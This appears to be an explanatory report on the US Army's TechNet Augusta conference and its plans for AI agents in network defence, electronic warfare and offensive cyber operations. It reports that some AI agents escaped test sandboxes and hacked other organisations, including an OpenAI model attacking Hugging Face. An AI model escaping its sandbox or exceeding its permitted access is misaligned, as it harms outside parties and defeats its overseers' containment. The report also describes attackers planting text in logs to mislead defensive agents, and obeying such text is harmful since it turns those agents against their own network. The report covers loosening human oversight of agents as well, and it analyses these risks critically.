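# TechNet Augusta and the US Army's plans for AI in cyber operations, electronic warfare and data

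## What is TechNet Augusta, and what does the Army use it for?

TechNet Augusta is a conference on military communications, cyber operations and electronic warfare, held each August in Augusta, Georgia. AFCEA International, a non-profit association of military, government and industry members, runs it with help from the US Army Cyber Center of Excellence, which trains the Army's specialists in those fields. Over three or four days, Army commanders and programme managers tell companies what they are building and what they hope to buy, and the companies show what they sell. Much of the discussion in August 2026 was about AI.

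AFCEA has more than 30,000 individual members and 1,600 corporate members, according to its *TechNet 2025 Solutions Showcase* (2025). The association also publishes SIGNAL Media, a news outlet that covers the conference. The event has met in Augusta since 2013. Destination Augusta, the city's tourism body, expected 5,000 visitors for the tenth anniversary (Augusta CEO, *AFCEA'S Technet Augusta Celebrates Its 10th Anniversary*, 2023). The tourism body later put the 2023 total at almost 6,000, more than half from outside Georgia and South Carolina, according to Augusta Business Daily's *Thousands attend 11th annual TechNet Augusta* (2024).

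AFCEA's own figures mostly cover exhibitors. It expected more than 160 in 2021, according to its *TechNet Augusta 2021 Sponsorship and Branding Opportunities*. In 2024 the main hall sold out, and AFCEA capped booth sizes to make room for some of the 100 or more member companies and government agencies on its waiting list, according to its *TechNet Augusta 2024 Supporting Partner Opportunities*. It also put up an air-conditioned tent in the street outside.

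### Fort Gordon and the Army's cyber organisations

Augusta suits the conference because Fort Gordon, home of the Army's cyber command and cyber school, is nearby. The Army renamed the base Fort Eisenhower in 2023 and restored the old name in 2025, so articles from those years may use either name.

US Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) has its headquarters there. It operates and defends the Army's networks and attacks enemy networks. Its commander in 2026 is Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank. The Cyber Center of Excellence, on the same base, trains cyber, signal and electronic warfare soldiers. It also writes their doctrine and the formal requirements for what new equipment has to do, so it is the natural choice to write questions for industry.

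The Army Network Enterprise Technology Command (NETCOM) runs and secures the Army's networks from day to day. *NETCOM showcases capabilities at TechNet Augusta 2026* (Archer, 2026) reports more than 1.1 million users of the Army's office software, about 200,000 users of its secret-level network, and roughly 10,000 cyber and IT staff worldwide. Staff from all these bodies attend the conference, along with the offices that buy the Army's equipment.

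A few technical terms recur in their discussions. Electronic warfare means detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radio and radar signals, and protecting one's own. The DODIN is the US military's worldwide information network; some officials now call it the DOWIN, after the Pentagon's newer name, the Department of War. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out a task in several steps, with limited human direction. If an analyst asks about a suspicious login, an agent might pull the records, search them, run a second query based on what it finds and write a summary. The model processes text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Suppliers usually bill by the token, so the cost of an agent that reads network logs all day rises in proportion to the text it reads and writes.

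### From problem statement to sales pitch

In the conference's most formal exchange between the Army and industry, the Cyber Center of Excellence writes a set of problem statements and companies reply with short abstracts. AFCEA publishes the abstracts in a booklet, and the firms with the best answers present them on stage at the event. For 2025 there were 11 problem statements (two are numbered 10). The booklet contains 51 abstracts from 35 organisations, all but one of them businesses. ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, supplied five.

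Some of the questions describe a piece of equipment. The first is a request for a stand-in for an enemy radio, one that can receive a cyber attack over the air and show the damage. Others are closer to market research, such as whether companies would test their products alongside competitors' and what trouble they have had adding AI to their own technology.

One of the two statements numbered 10 concerns the defence of networks in the field. The Army wanted to know how far a company could use AI to imitate the methods of a capable enemy state, so that defenders could find their weak points before a real attacker did. It wanted the AI to help the defenders at the same time, by spotting threats and tracking how data moves across the Army's network and the networks it shares with allies. The Army also asked for an "agentless" capability, meaning one that doesn't need a small program on each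 machine to report back. Network security specialists call such a program an "agent", a term unrelated to AI agents.

Only one abstract in the booklet, from the data company VAST Federal, includes the number of the statement it addresses, so matching answers to this question takes some judgement. Four others fit the subject well.

Armis, a security company, came closest to the wording of the Army's question. Its product maps every device on a network without installing anything on them, then builds a digital copy of the network. AI models compare the weaknesses in that copy with known attack methods to predict where an intruder would probably get in and move next. The Army had asked for an imitation of an attack, but this product forecasts one. SealingTech addressed the second half of the question with Operator X, an assistant for cyber defenders that combines language models with a search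 of reference material and connects to the Pentagon's own cyber tools. The company built it to work offline and on the move, and reported that choosing models carefully had cut the graphics memory it needs to a third.

The other two answers are further from a product. Peraton, a defence contractor, listed ways AI can help imitate an attacker, including agents that change tactics as the defenders respond and malware that rewrites itself to avoid detection. Red Hat, a software company, proposed an architecture for moving in stages from human operation to machine-assisted human decisions and then to "fully autonomous cyber resilience", with controls to keep the AI within limits.

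None of the four abstracts gives a detection rate, a price or the result of a trial with soldiers. Tim Singletary of Peraton raised one of the booklet's sharper doubts about such products in another abstract, where he also recommended Peraton's own AI product. He wrote that even the newest AI detection methods had already proved unreliable, because attackers can mix unrelated data into an attack and so teach the detector to look for the wrong pattern.

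The Army can learn from a page of vendor prose that a product exists and roughly what it does, but it needs a different kind of event to find out whether the product works. One example is Cyber Quest at Fort Gordon, where Army Reserve data teams evaluated new technology in June 2025 (Chlosta, 2025, *75th USARIC evaluates emerging Army technologies at Cyber Quest 25*).

### News from the stage

Officials also save announcements for the conference. On August 19, 2026, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, told the audience to expect a solicitation within a day or two for Project Griffin, an effort to have AI agents respond to cyber attacks. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* quotes him as cautioning, "We may or may not come out with a pilot."

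On Thursday, companies that had heard about the need the day before could listen to a panel of the people who buy such things. *Cyber Overmatch* (2026), the U.S. Army Cyber Center of Excellence's handout for the panel, lists Col. David Bergmann, the Army's project manager for cyber warfare, as the moderator. It lists the product managers for defensive and for offensive cyber tools among the speakers.

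On the same Wednesday, Eubank disclosed Task Force Lexington, an ARCYBER unit that builds AI agents. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that ARCYBER had set up the unit in April. The date of an announcement in Augusta may therefore be a poor guide to when the work began.

### AI's place in the programme

TechNet Augusta's official themes for 2024 to 2026 do not mention AI. The 2024 theme was "Transform, Align, Accelerate for Pacing Challenges". A pacing challenge is the Pentagon's term for the rival, chiefly China, against which the US measures its own forces. The 2025 theme was "non-kinetic dominance in multidomain operations". Non-kinetic means without bullets or bombs, for example by jamming or hacking, and multidomain operations combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2026* gives that year's theme as "C2/Counter C2 in Support of Army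 Warfighting". C2 is command and control, or how commanders direct their forces, and counter-C2 is breaking the enemy's.

AI has become more prominent in the conference's material and coverage since 2024. That year, AFCEA promised discussion of the network, security and training, and did not mention AI, according to the page now headed *Join us for TechNet Augusta 2025*. In 2025, four of the 11 problem statements mentioned AI or machine learning, as did a large share of the replies. But none of the eight SIGNAL stories listed in AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2025 Coverage* (2025) has AI in its headline. They are mostly about electronic warfare and Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the Army's programme for shared data and software. Two of the six headlines in AFCEA's *TechNet Augusta 2026 Coverage* (2026) mention AI, and SIGNAL ran further stories on AI agents.

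Headlines are a crude measure, and editors choose them, but the independent trade press saw a similar shift. Breaking Defense's *Evolving under strain* (2025) lists the rise of AI alongside government reorganisation and staff cuts. The same outlet called AI a central theme of the 2026 conference, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest on the site Newsroom America.

Probably the biggest change in 2026 was that the Army's own officers described AI agents they were building, whereas in 2025 the Army had asked companies what AI could do for it and what made it hard to use. Eubank told the conference that a group of about ten people inside ARCYBER develops and trains the agents, according to AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). NETCOM's commander, Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, sat on a panel titled "AI, ADOCs, and All Things Cyber" (ADOC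 is the Army's new data operations centre). AFCEA reported that Col. John Hosey, commandant of the Army Cyber School, asked listeners to think of battlefield data as a weapon system, with data as the ammunition and AI as the firing mechanism.

### Officials, sellers and reporters

Nearly everything the public learns from TechNet Augusta comes from officials speaking to people who hope to sell to their organisations. The speakers want companies to invest in their programmes, so they have reason to make needs sound urgent and programmes sound active. They also have reason to leave things out. AFCEA's *About TechNet Augusta* warns attendees that foreign adversaries use conferences to collect information.

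The remarks then reach readers with little independent reporting in between. AFCEA, the organiser, owns SIGNAL, and Archer's account of NETCOM at the conference is the Army's own, published on its website. Even a distant local newspaper may add little. Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents* (2026) leans heavily on a press release. Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop help by sending reporters who work for neither AFCEA nor the Army, but they are often reporting the same speech. DefenseScoop and SIGNAL both reported Task Force Lexington, but both got the information from Eubank, so their agreement confirms little beyond what Eubank said.

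A named general's statement at the conference is good evidence of whether a unit exists, who leads it and when a solicitation is due, because it is on the record and others can soon check it. The talks are weak evidence that any of the technology performs as described, because speakers don't have to show test results and few do.

### Paying for access

Published criticism of TechNet Augusta as a route to contracts is scarce, but the prices give grounds for it. Serving military and government staff attended free in 2026, while industry tickets cost $975 for AFCEA members and $1,225 for non-members, according to GovEvents' *TechNet Augusta 2026*. For 2027, AFCEA's *Exhibiting Opportunities* offers floor space in the main hall at $68 per square foot for members and $79 for others, so a ten-by-ten-foot booth costs $6,800 or $7,900. A private meeting room costs $23,500, compared with $17,500 for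 a member with a booth in 2024, and companies that have exhibited before get first refusal. Small businesses get a discount only if they have joined AFCEA. AFCEA also sells sponsorships of keynotes and panels at a sister conference, TechNet Cyber, and its *TechNet Cyber Supporting Partner Opportunities* lists them under "Thought Leadership & Influence".

The vendors and military officials at the conference also know each other well. Joseph Wingo, who wrote the Armis abstract, was director of operations at the Air Force's cyber command until he retired in 2024. Raj Iyer, who offered the Army AI hardware in the same booklet, used to be its chief information officer and oversaw its $18 billion budget for cyber and IT. These ties aren't improper in themselves, but they put a newcomer with a better product and no former colleagues in uniform at a disadvantage.

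The case for TechNet Augusta is that it helps the Army find out what it can buy and helps companies find out what the Army needs. Archer argues that NETCOM's experts gave firms an insight into the Army's requirements and got access to commercial technology and expertise in return. The event is also open to anyone who pays $1,225, while some alternatives are more restricted. Before Pugh spoke about Project Griffin in Augusta, the Army had already worked through the underlying problem with executives from 14 companies at the Pentagon in April, as the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes.

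Exhibitors still have to win contracts through a written solicitation and a formal bid. The Army also keeps some distance from AFCEA, the event's host. The notice for another AFCEA event in 2026, an industry day on Army intelligence, states that the Army does not endorse the association (GovEvents, *AFCEA International*). Exhibitors pay for an earlier and fuller idea of what the Army wants, and they keep that advantage even if the later bidding is fair.

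## How are AI agents used to defend Army networks?

NETCOM's commander, McPhail, told the conference in August 2026 that the command faces 1.2 million cyber attacks a day, according to AFCEA's *NETCOM’s Wish*. The article doesn't define an attack, and counts this large usually include every automated probe. NETCOM already stops much of this traffic without AI agents. Its Global Cyber Center gathers readings from tens of thousands of sensors and carries out millions of automated defences a day, according to *The Principal Cyber Advisor to the Secretary of the Army visits NETCOM* (Archer, 2026).

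A simple defence of this kind might block all traffic from a known hostile address. Harder cases fit no rule, and someone has to work out, for example, whether an odd login belongs to an intruder or to an administrator working late. Analysts settle these cases by reading sensor data, but the Army collects more than they can read.

### Finding threats in the data

Much of that data goes into Gabriel Nimbus, ARCYBER's platform for storing and searching records of network activity. It collects logs from computers and other devices almost in real time, and the Army doubled the number of devices feeding it over a few years, according to AFCEA's *Big Data Enables Artificial Intelligence on Army Networks*. The added devices gave analysts a better view of the network but also more logs to read.

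ARCYBER has since added two AI tools, which Garrett (2026) describes in *Speed as a Weapon*, an article published by the command. NimbusAI flags suspected threats for the analyst, and GuardianGPT lets the analyst ask questions about the data in ordinary English. Capt. Ryan Brown, who works on the platform, told Garrett that NimbusAI "empowers one analyst to act as many", but the article gives no measurements to support this.

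Panoptic Junction, a threat detector that dates from the Biden administration, examines how a system is built and compares the design with intelligence about attackers to identify which weaknesses need the closest watch. Morgan Adamski, then executive director of US Cyber Command, said an early pilot improved detection of hostile activity and gave advice on hardening systems in real time, according to SC Media's *New Army Cyber Command AI tool shows promise*. The prototype detected malicious activity 87% of the time, and in August 2025 ARCYBER was expanding it into a 12-month pilot on working systems, according to FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025).

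The 87% is hard to judge without a false alarm rate. If a detector checked a million harmless events a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 false alarms to clear each day.

All these tools leave the response to a person. "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection," Pugh told reporters in April 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. He wanted agents that could also act on what they found.

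### Task Force Lexington

Task Force Lexington, ARCYBER's group of about ten agent builders, started work that same month. Visits to technologists on the West Coast had convinced members of the command that a small group with no other duties was the best way to bring in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. The group also writes what Eubank calls harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls how it uses them.

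The task force gives an agent a work role that already exists for people, such as host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of intrusion), along with that role's job qualification record. The agent then trains to the same standard as a person. It must qualify before it goes on a mission, according to TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces*.

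Agents first practice in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be sealed off from real systems. They then work on the Army's network while a person watches. Staff check an agent's results before it moves to the next task, and when it makes a mistake, they show it the right method and send it back for retraining. Agents that do well get more freedom. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," Eubank said in October, in DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

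Eubank doesn't explain in his published remarks what retraining involves. Engineers can adjust the model with new examples or just rewrite its instructions, which is quicker and cheaper. The choice affects safety because an adjusted model may behave differently on tasks it had already passed, and someone would have to test it on them again.

The task force's first agents took about 45 days to train. Some do modest work, such as helping to write situation reports, while others play the attacker in exercises or hunt for intruders on the DODIN.

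Eubank also gave a count of 17 mission elements, but the two outlets that reported it differ on what it includes. AFCEA lists 17 agentic mission elements, and separately mentions an agentic red team (which imitates attackers) and the mission elements of cyber protection teams. These teams are military units that search networks for intruders and help remove them. DefenseScoop reports "17 agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements", so its total may include teams of people. Neither article gives the number of agents in an element, so the figure is a poor guide to the size of the effort.

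By October the task force had "mapped out" a whole cyber protection team made up of agents, including network analysts and analytic support. It was also sharing its tools with the Pentagon's cyber defence command.

Eubank claimed that month that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytic support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That is about 90 times faster in calendar time. Software can read logs that fast, but Ceder doesn't name the task or say whether anyone compared the agent's findings with the officer's.

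ARCYBER built these agents without commercial frontier models, the most capable models that large AI companies sell. Eubank said this was deliberate, because he wanted to show that the command could do the work with some help from industry but without the biggest firms. He also cited the cost of tokens, which is a problem across the Army, and the lack of rules for governing AI. Without such rules, he said, "we're going to price ourselves out of business."

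The argument about cost is strong for agents that read logs all day. However, the agents would probably be somewhat less capable on the hardest cases, and an enemy state may not accept the same limitation.

Besides the task force's agents, ARCYBER wants agents that attack, under a separate programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. Biddle (2026) reported on the programme in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, using internal documents.

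### From a tabletop exercise to Project Griffin

While Lexington was getting started, Pugh's office was asking industry for agents that could respond to attacks. On April 27, 2026, it brought executives from 14 companies to the Pentagon for half a day. They worked through a crisis scenario set in the Indo-Pacific in 2027, in which an enemy's AI launched repeated cyber attacks and adapted each one to the Army's defences. The Army asked them which existing AI tools would help and how to protect a network that mixes old and new equipment.

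Others at the Pentagon also worry about the age of that equipment. In September Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, who leads the Pentagon's cyber defence command, warned that decades of delayed maintenance had left networks in "potential peril", according to DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026).

The exercise was a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions, so the Army got informed opinions but no evidence that agents would have stopped the attacks. Some of the advisers had products to sell. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* named 12 of the companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eubank wrote down 19 lessons, none of which was a product. The biggest lesson for ARCYBER was that it had to decide how much risk to accept from agents.

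The exercise led to a programme called Army Rapid Development of Cyber Defense Systems. The Army's solicitation shortens this to ARDS, though AFCEA spells it ARDIS and Breaking Defense ARDCS. It follows the model of Project ARIA, the Army's broader effort to adopt AI quickly. Pugh's office began with about 20 ideas and AFCEA reported that it had narrowed them to three:

- Project Griffin, to have agents respond to attacks as well as detect them.
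- An extension of Panoptic Junction, to let it act on the threats it finds and to add agents that deceive intruders.
- "Purple teams", which would use agents to assess the security of the Army's network and of its suppliers. The name comes from mixing red teams, who attack, with blue teams, who defend.

Pugh wants a monthly report on each, with the people who can remove obstacles in the room. He also wants dedicated money, because ARCYBER can't pay for AI out of its operating budget alone, according to Breaking Defense's *Army cyber defenses need ‘dedicated funding’ for AI, top official says* (2026).

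The Army started with Griffin, publishing its solicitation on August 20 and giving companies a week to reply. More than 100 replied, and the Army narrowed them to ten and then to two, AWS and the technology services company World Wide Technology (WWT). The pilot is worth a combined $2.6 million to the two companies, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). WWT is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use. Task Force Secure, a unit of ARCYBER, will run the finished system.

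AWS took part in the April exercise, so it helped the Army think through the problem before winning a share of the work. Axios didn't name WWT as a participant, but two participants asked to stay anonymous. The competition was wide, with over 100 bids, but companies had only a week to write proposals, and any company that had already spent half a day on the subject with the Army's leaders had a head start.

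In May the U.S. Army described a plan to pilot promising tools within 30 to 90 days. The Army took six months after the exercise to choose vendors for Griffin. That is still quick for a military purchase, but as of late October 2026 the Army had published no results from the pilot.

### How IRON would handle an alert

The Army wants Project Griffin to produce a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. It would take in security alerts from many sensors, separate real threats from false alarms and order a response, according to the solicitation text in IC News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*.

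IRON would send commands to security tools the Army already has, such as Microsoft Defender or Tychon, which manages the computers on a network. Those tools would do any blocking. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reported that the commands cover seven functions for now, from placing a temporary firewall block to patching a vulnerability.

Administrators would control the system through confidence thresholds. IRON must estimate how likely it is that an alert is a real attack, and the thresholds determine how strong a response that estimate allows. People can set, change and audit the thresholds by hand. The Army also wants a service ticket for every action, as an audit trail. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function would reverse commands IRON had already sent.

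This example and its numbers are invented. At 3 a.m. an administrator's account logs in to 40 servers in two minutes, from a laptop it has never used. A sensor raises an alert. IRON checks the maintenance schedule and finds nothing planned for that night. It also finds that Defender has just detected a password-stealing program on the laptop, and it estimates a 92% chance of an attack.

The administrators have set IRON to record anything that scores below 50%, impose a temporary firewall block for scores between 50% and 90%, and cut the machine off from the network above 90%. Here the score is above 90%, so IRON sends Defender a command to isolate the laptop and opens a ticket with the evidence, the score and the command.

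An analyst reads the ticket at 8 a.m. and phones the administrator, who had been installing an emergency fix. The "password stealer" was a legitimate testing tool. The analyst presses undo and the laptop reconnects, but the servers have gone five hours without the fix. The kill switch would not have helped, because IRON had finished acting before anyone looked.

If the thresholds are too low, IRON will cut off the Army's own people, perhaps in the middle of an operation, and if they are too high, it will leave intruders on the network. The scores also have to be accurate, so that of 100 alerts IRON rates at 92%, about 92 prove to be attacks. The Army can check this by comparing old tickets with what analysts later concluded, which is a good reason to insist on the audit trail.

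### Who carries the risk

ARCYBER's basic rule is that people are responsible for whatever an agent does. "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf," Eubank said in August. Staff meet daily to set guardrails and discuss which risks a person must decide on and which ones an agent might. A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent that has done a routine task under human observation may continue doing it unsupervised.

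The Army distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. In August Eubank described people as both "in and on the loop". In October he told an audience in Washington that all work was "safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Ceder adds that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. An agent can do a lot between daily checks, so unless people also approve the steps in between, some of this work sounds closer to on the loop.

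Eubank said that ARCYBER based the guardrails for AI agents on what people had learned from running, defending and attacking networks, and that it now had to work out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". After the April exercise, he asked his staff to draw up a scale of acceptable risk. Pugh suggested that the right amount of human involvement might be lower in wartime, when attacks come faster and delay does more harm.

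There is a clear case for loosening the agents' settings during a war, but that is also when wrongly isolating a computer could do the most harm and an enemy would be trying hardest to fool the agents. The Army would need to test the looser settings in peacetime.

The Army's acting chief information officer, Gabriele Chiulli, said many of its policies "don't make sense" for what it wants to do with agents, according to AFCEA's *The Army Positions Its Networks, IT and Schoolhouse for a Complicated Future*. Pugh also acknowledged open policy and legal questions about letting agents respond on their own.

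### Agents as targets, and agents that get out

An agent that can isolate computers and change firewalls is a valuable target for an enemy to take over. Wayne Sok, the product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, told companies at TechNet Augusta, "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." Attackers might not need to break in. They could mislead an agent by planting text in a log or file name that it reads, or make IRON cut off healthy machines if they learned what triggers it.

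Sok asked industry for help deploying agents securely. The solicitation also requires a zero-trust design, which assumes that an intruder is already inside the network and so grants nothing access based only on its location there. That should limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but the agent still needs enough access to do its job. In April, Eubank had told reporters that the Army was only beginning to work out how to protect its own AI, according to Axios.

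Agents can also do harm when no enemy is involved. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. DefenseScoop reported that in one case an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These escapes are directly relevant to Lexington's method, which relies on a sandbox to keep an agent's early mistakes away from real systems.

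Sok called the incident a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it. "Now think of the intended effects," he added, referring to what an enemy could do with such agents on purpose. That threat is a good reason to want fast defences, but it is little evidence that the Army could control its own agents better than OpenAI did.

Eubank answered more directly in October. He said that none of ARCYBER's agents "have strayed to this point", and credited tight limits. The command treats each agent as a basic human operator, he said, and "they're only allowed to do so much". Narrow roles and restricted access are sensible precautions, but the record he cited covered only about six months of agents working under close supervision, and it came from the command that built them. It can't show how the agents would behave once ARCYBER loosens those limits.

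McPhail's first request to industry was for a digital twin of the Army's part of the DODIN, a secure replica in which NETCOM could test AI and look for weaknesses. She called it "a big ask" and suggested starting small. Until NETCOM has one, it will probably find some faults only on the real network.

### Approving actions at machine speed

The Army wants people to stay in control but also wants to respond to threats faster than people can. "We need it to do it at the machine speed," Sok said. Eubank went further in April, telling reporters that if AI only assists people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe".

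If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million attacks NETCOM faces each day needed a decision from an analyst, that would be 1,200 decisions a day, or one every 72 seconds. A team of analysts could approve that many, though probably without much thought about each. They could not keep up with the attack the Army imagined in April, in which thousands of agents would strike at once.

IRON's thresholds could avoid this problem because people would make the decision in advance. An administrator who sets the level for isolating a computer has in effect approved every isolation above it, and analysts review the tickets afterwards. This may well be the best arrangement available, and the Army's older automated defences presumably work similarly. However, an AI model's judgement of an unfamiliar case is harder to predict than a fixed rule, which does the same thing every time.

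Pugh described Griffin's agents as responding "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". The solicitation his office prompted already asks for an autonomous system that executes defensive actions automatically, without a human in the loop in the ordinary sense.

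## What is AI's role in electronic warfare and in attacks on enemy networks?

AI's role in the Army's electronic warfare is still small. The Army has developed a tool that writes code to change radio signals, and hopes AI will eventually take some actions by itself. The Army's plan for attacking enemy networks is more ambitious. ARCYBER wants agents that find and disable targets with little human supervision, and in October 2026 it picked a company's bid to build them.

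### Detecting, identifying, locating and jamming

Suppose an enemy steers a drone by radio towards a platoon. The platoon's electronic warfare team first has to detect the radio link among the signals from nearby phones, radios and radars. It identifies the link by comparing its frequency and pattern with a library of known signals. To locate the pilot, the team takes bearings on the transmitter from two or more places and finds where the lines cross. It can then deceive the drone with false signals, or jam the link by transmitting noise on the same frequency to block the pilot's commands. It can also pass the pilot's position to the artillery. The U.S. Army's *Harnessing SIGINT and EW for Tactical Dominance*, a guide for combat leaders, describes much the same sequence.

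Jamming is risky because a jammer emits a powerful signal that the enemy can use to locate it. "Once you emit, you are a target," Laurence Mixon, a senior civilian in the Army's electronic warfare acquisition office, said in Breaking Defense's *Army will seek new airborne jammer, lightweight ground EW in 2026*.

The team also depends on its signal library. If a signal isn't in it, specialists have to analyse the signal, devise a countermeasure and load it into the equipment. The Army calls this process reprogramming. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that devising a countermeasure could take months in the past, and the Army wants AI to help do it quickly on the battlefield.

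### Drones that change their signals

Software-defined radios have made this problem worse. Older radios build much of the signal with fixed circuits, but software-defined radios do it in code. So an enemy can change a drone's frequency or waveform (the form of the signal that carries the information) with a software update.

Chief Warrant Officer 5 Richard Godfrey, who advises the Army office that develops cyber requirements, said on a panel at TechNet Augusta in August 2025 that drones don't all use the same frequencies and may not even use the same waveform. He wanted the Army to spot a new signal and create a counter while the drone was still crossing the battlefield, but he doubted that it could do so in the next ten years, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Modifies Its EW Approach To Counter Drones and More*.

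For example, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers ten kilometres in six minutes. If a countermeasure now takes three months to produce, the Army would have to work more than 20,000 times faster to finish in that time.

Godfrey described the hardest case, stopping the first drone that uses a new signal. A counter that took a day would be too late for that drone, but it could stop the next day's drones if the enemy hadn't changed the signal again. So faster reprogramming could save many lives long before the Army met Godfrey's standard.

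David May of the Cyber Center of Excellence gave the panel an example from Ukraine's advance into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. He said the Ukrainians had the latest electronic warfare software and had changed frequencies to support their drone attacks, and that the Russians were unaware of this. May called drones and electronic warfare the two major reasons the advance succeeded. He probably understated other causes, such as Russia's thin defences on that part of the border, but the example shows how much an army can gain by changing its signals before the enemy notices.

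Even faster reprogramming can't stop every drone. Both sides in Ukraine control some drones through fibre-optic cables, so there is no radio link to jam. Eric Bowes of the Army Reprogramming Analysis Team told the panel there was no "silver bullet". He expected the answer to combine electronic measures with conventional weapons and directed energy, such as lasers.

### The tool that writes waveform code

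The Army's clearest example of AI in electronic warfare is a tool that generates code to alter radio waveforms. Bowes's team, which keeps the Army's electronic warfare equipment up to date with new threats, was developing it in July 2025. Nicholaus Saacks, a senior official at the team's parent command, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the work was "all about time", because soldiers under an electronic threat can't continue their mission. The developers hoped the tool would save soldiers minutes when reprogramming a device.

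By December the team had developed the tool by combining its own simulation software with AI Flow, according to the Army article *From AI to Advanced Manufacturing* (Gonzalez, 2025). AI Flow is a platform of AI agents that the command built for office work such as summarising reports. It had only been through a proof of concept in the 2025 fiscal year, according to an Army text on the site Soldier Systems.

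Gonzalez doesn't report that any unit has the tool, or how often its code works. Someone also has to check that a new waveform defeats the threat and doesn't jam friendly radios, which might take longer than writing the code. The simulation software may help, since it could let the team try a waveform without transmitting it.

AI could also help to identify signals. Engineers can train a model on labelled recordings to recognise types of signal, much as an image classifier recognises types of animal. The model might classify an unfamiliar signal as probably a drone's video link, even if that exact signal isn't in the library. It would be least reliable on signals unlike any in its training data, which an enemy has most reason to invent. There is little public evidence that Army units already rely on such a classifier.

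Some of the time savings don't need AI. *Army researchers speed up delivery of electromagnetic warfare capabilities* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes DynamIQ, an Army research programme that moves proven jamming techniques from one piece of hardware to another in hours. The researchers wrote each technique as a module that doesn't depend on a particular device, and the article doesn't mention AI. The Army demonstrated the work at two trials in 2025. DynamIQ only helps with existing techniques, so the Army would still need another way to invent a counter to a new signal.

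At the 2025 conference, Lt. Gen. Maria Barrett, then ARCYBER's commander, had a larger role in mind for AI, which the Army wanted to use over the long term for autonomous electronic warfare actions, FedTech (2025) reported. FedTech doesn't list these actions, but they could include jamming a signal without waiting for a soldier to decide.

### AI and electronic warfare at the 2026 conference

Most discussion of AI in August 2026 was about networks and data. In its handout for the "Cyber Overmatch" panel, the U.S. Army Cyber Center of Excellence promised AI-driven defences for the Army's own network. It also promised "tactical Cyber Electromagnetic Activities", the Army's term for combined cyber and electronic warfare, to break up the enemy's command and control, but did not mention AI in that context.

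Two signal officers back from advising Ukraine linked AI to electronic warfare. They described a war in which an enemy can detect and target almost any emission within minutes, according to DefenseScoop's *Back from Ukraine support mission*. First Lt. R. Forrest Ansell Jr. said that Ukrainian soldiers produce more than 600 terabytes of data a day and rely on AI to analyse it. That is about seven gigabytes a second, far more than people could go through. But the figure includes data from drones and many kinds of sensors, so it is little evidence of how well AI handles radio signals.

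### What units have, and what they are waiting for

Most of the Army's recent progress in electronic warfare has been in organisation and ordinary equipment. It published an electronic warfare strategy in March 2025 and set up a group of three-star generals to oversee it. May told the 2025 panel that the Army would double the size of the electronic warfare platoon in its mobile brigades and build 18 electronic warfare companies within five years. The Army expected to start activating companies in its divisions around fiscal year 2028. It was also changing its policies to make reprogramming easier.

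Maj. Nelson Godbolt, an instructor at the Army Cyber School, said that basic training did not cover electronic warfare when he began studying the lessons of the war in Ukraine, according to AFCEA's *U.S. Army Plays Catch-Up to Russian EW Operations*.

The equipment is at several different stages:

- **Being delivered:** The Spectrum Situational Awareness System measures a command post's own emissions, so that soldiers can find a stray phone or radio before the enemy does. The Army planned to deliver nine in September 2026 and to reach 46 by July 2027. DefenseScoop's *Army will soon deliver first batch of detection tools* (2026) mentions no AI in it.
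- **On order:** In September 2026 the Army awarded two sensor contracts worth nearly $196 million in total, the first production deals under a call for electronic warfare equipment that it had announced in April (Lawrence (2026), in *Army awards $196M for sensors in first production contracts*, reported the awards).
- **Still to be designed:** The Army dropped its planned long-range jammers for aircraft and trucks in 2025, after years of work. It then planned to experiment with a smaller airborne jammer in 2026 and to spend one to two years on prototypes of a ground system.

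The Army requested $444 million for electronic warfare and signals intelligence in fiscal year 2027, Janes reported. That is less than 0.2% of its total budget request. A shortage of jammers may limit what AI can do for the Army in the next few years, because a unit can't use a new waveform without equipment to transmit it.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

Soldiers, such as those in the 780th Military Intelligence Brigade, have done most of the Army's hacking so far. ARCYBER wants to give some of this work to AI agents through ECHOTRIBBLE, according to documents that Biddle obtained. In a document for potential contractors, the command described agents "designed to autonomously navigate infrastructures" and capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets".

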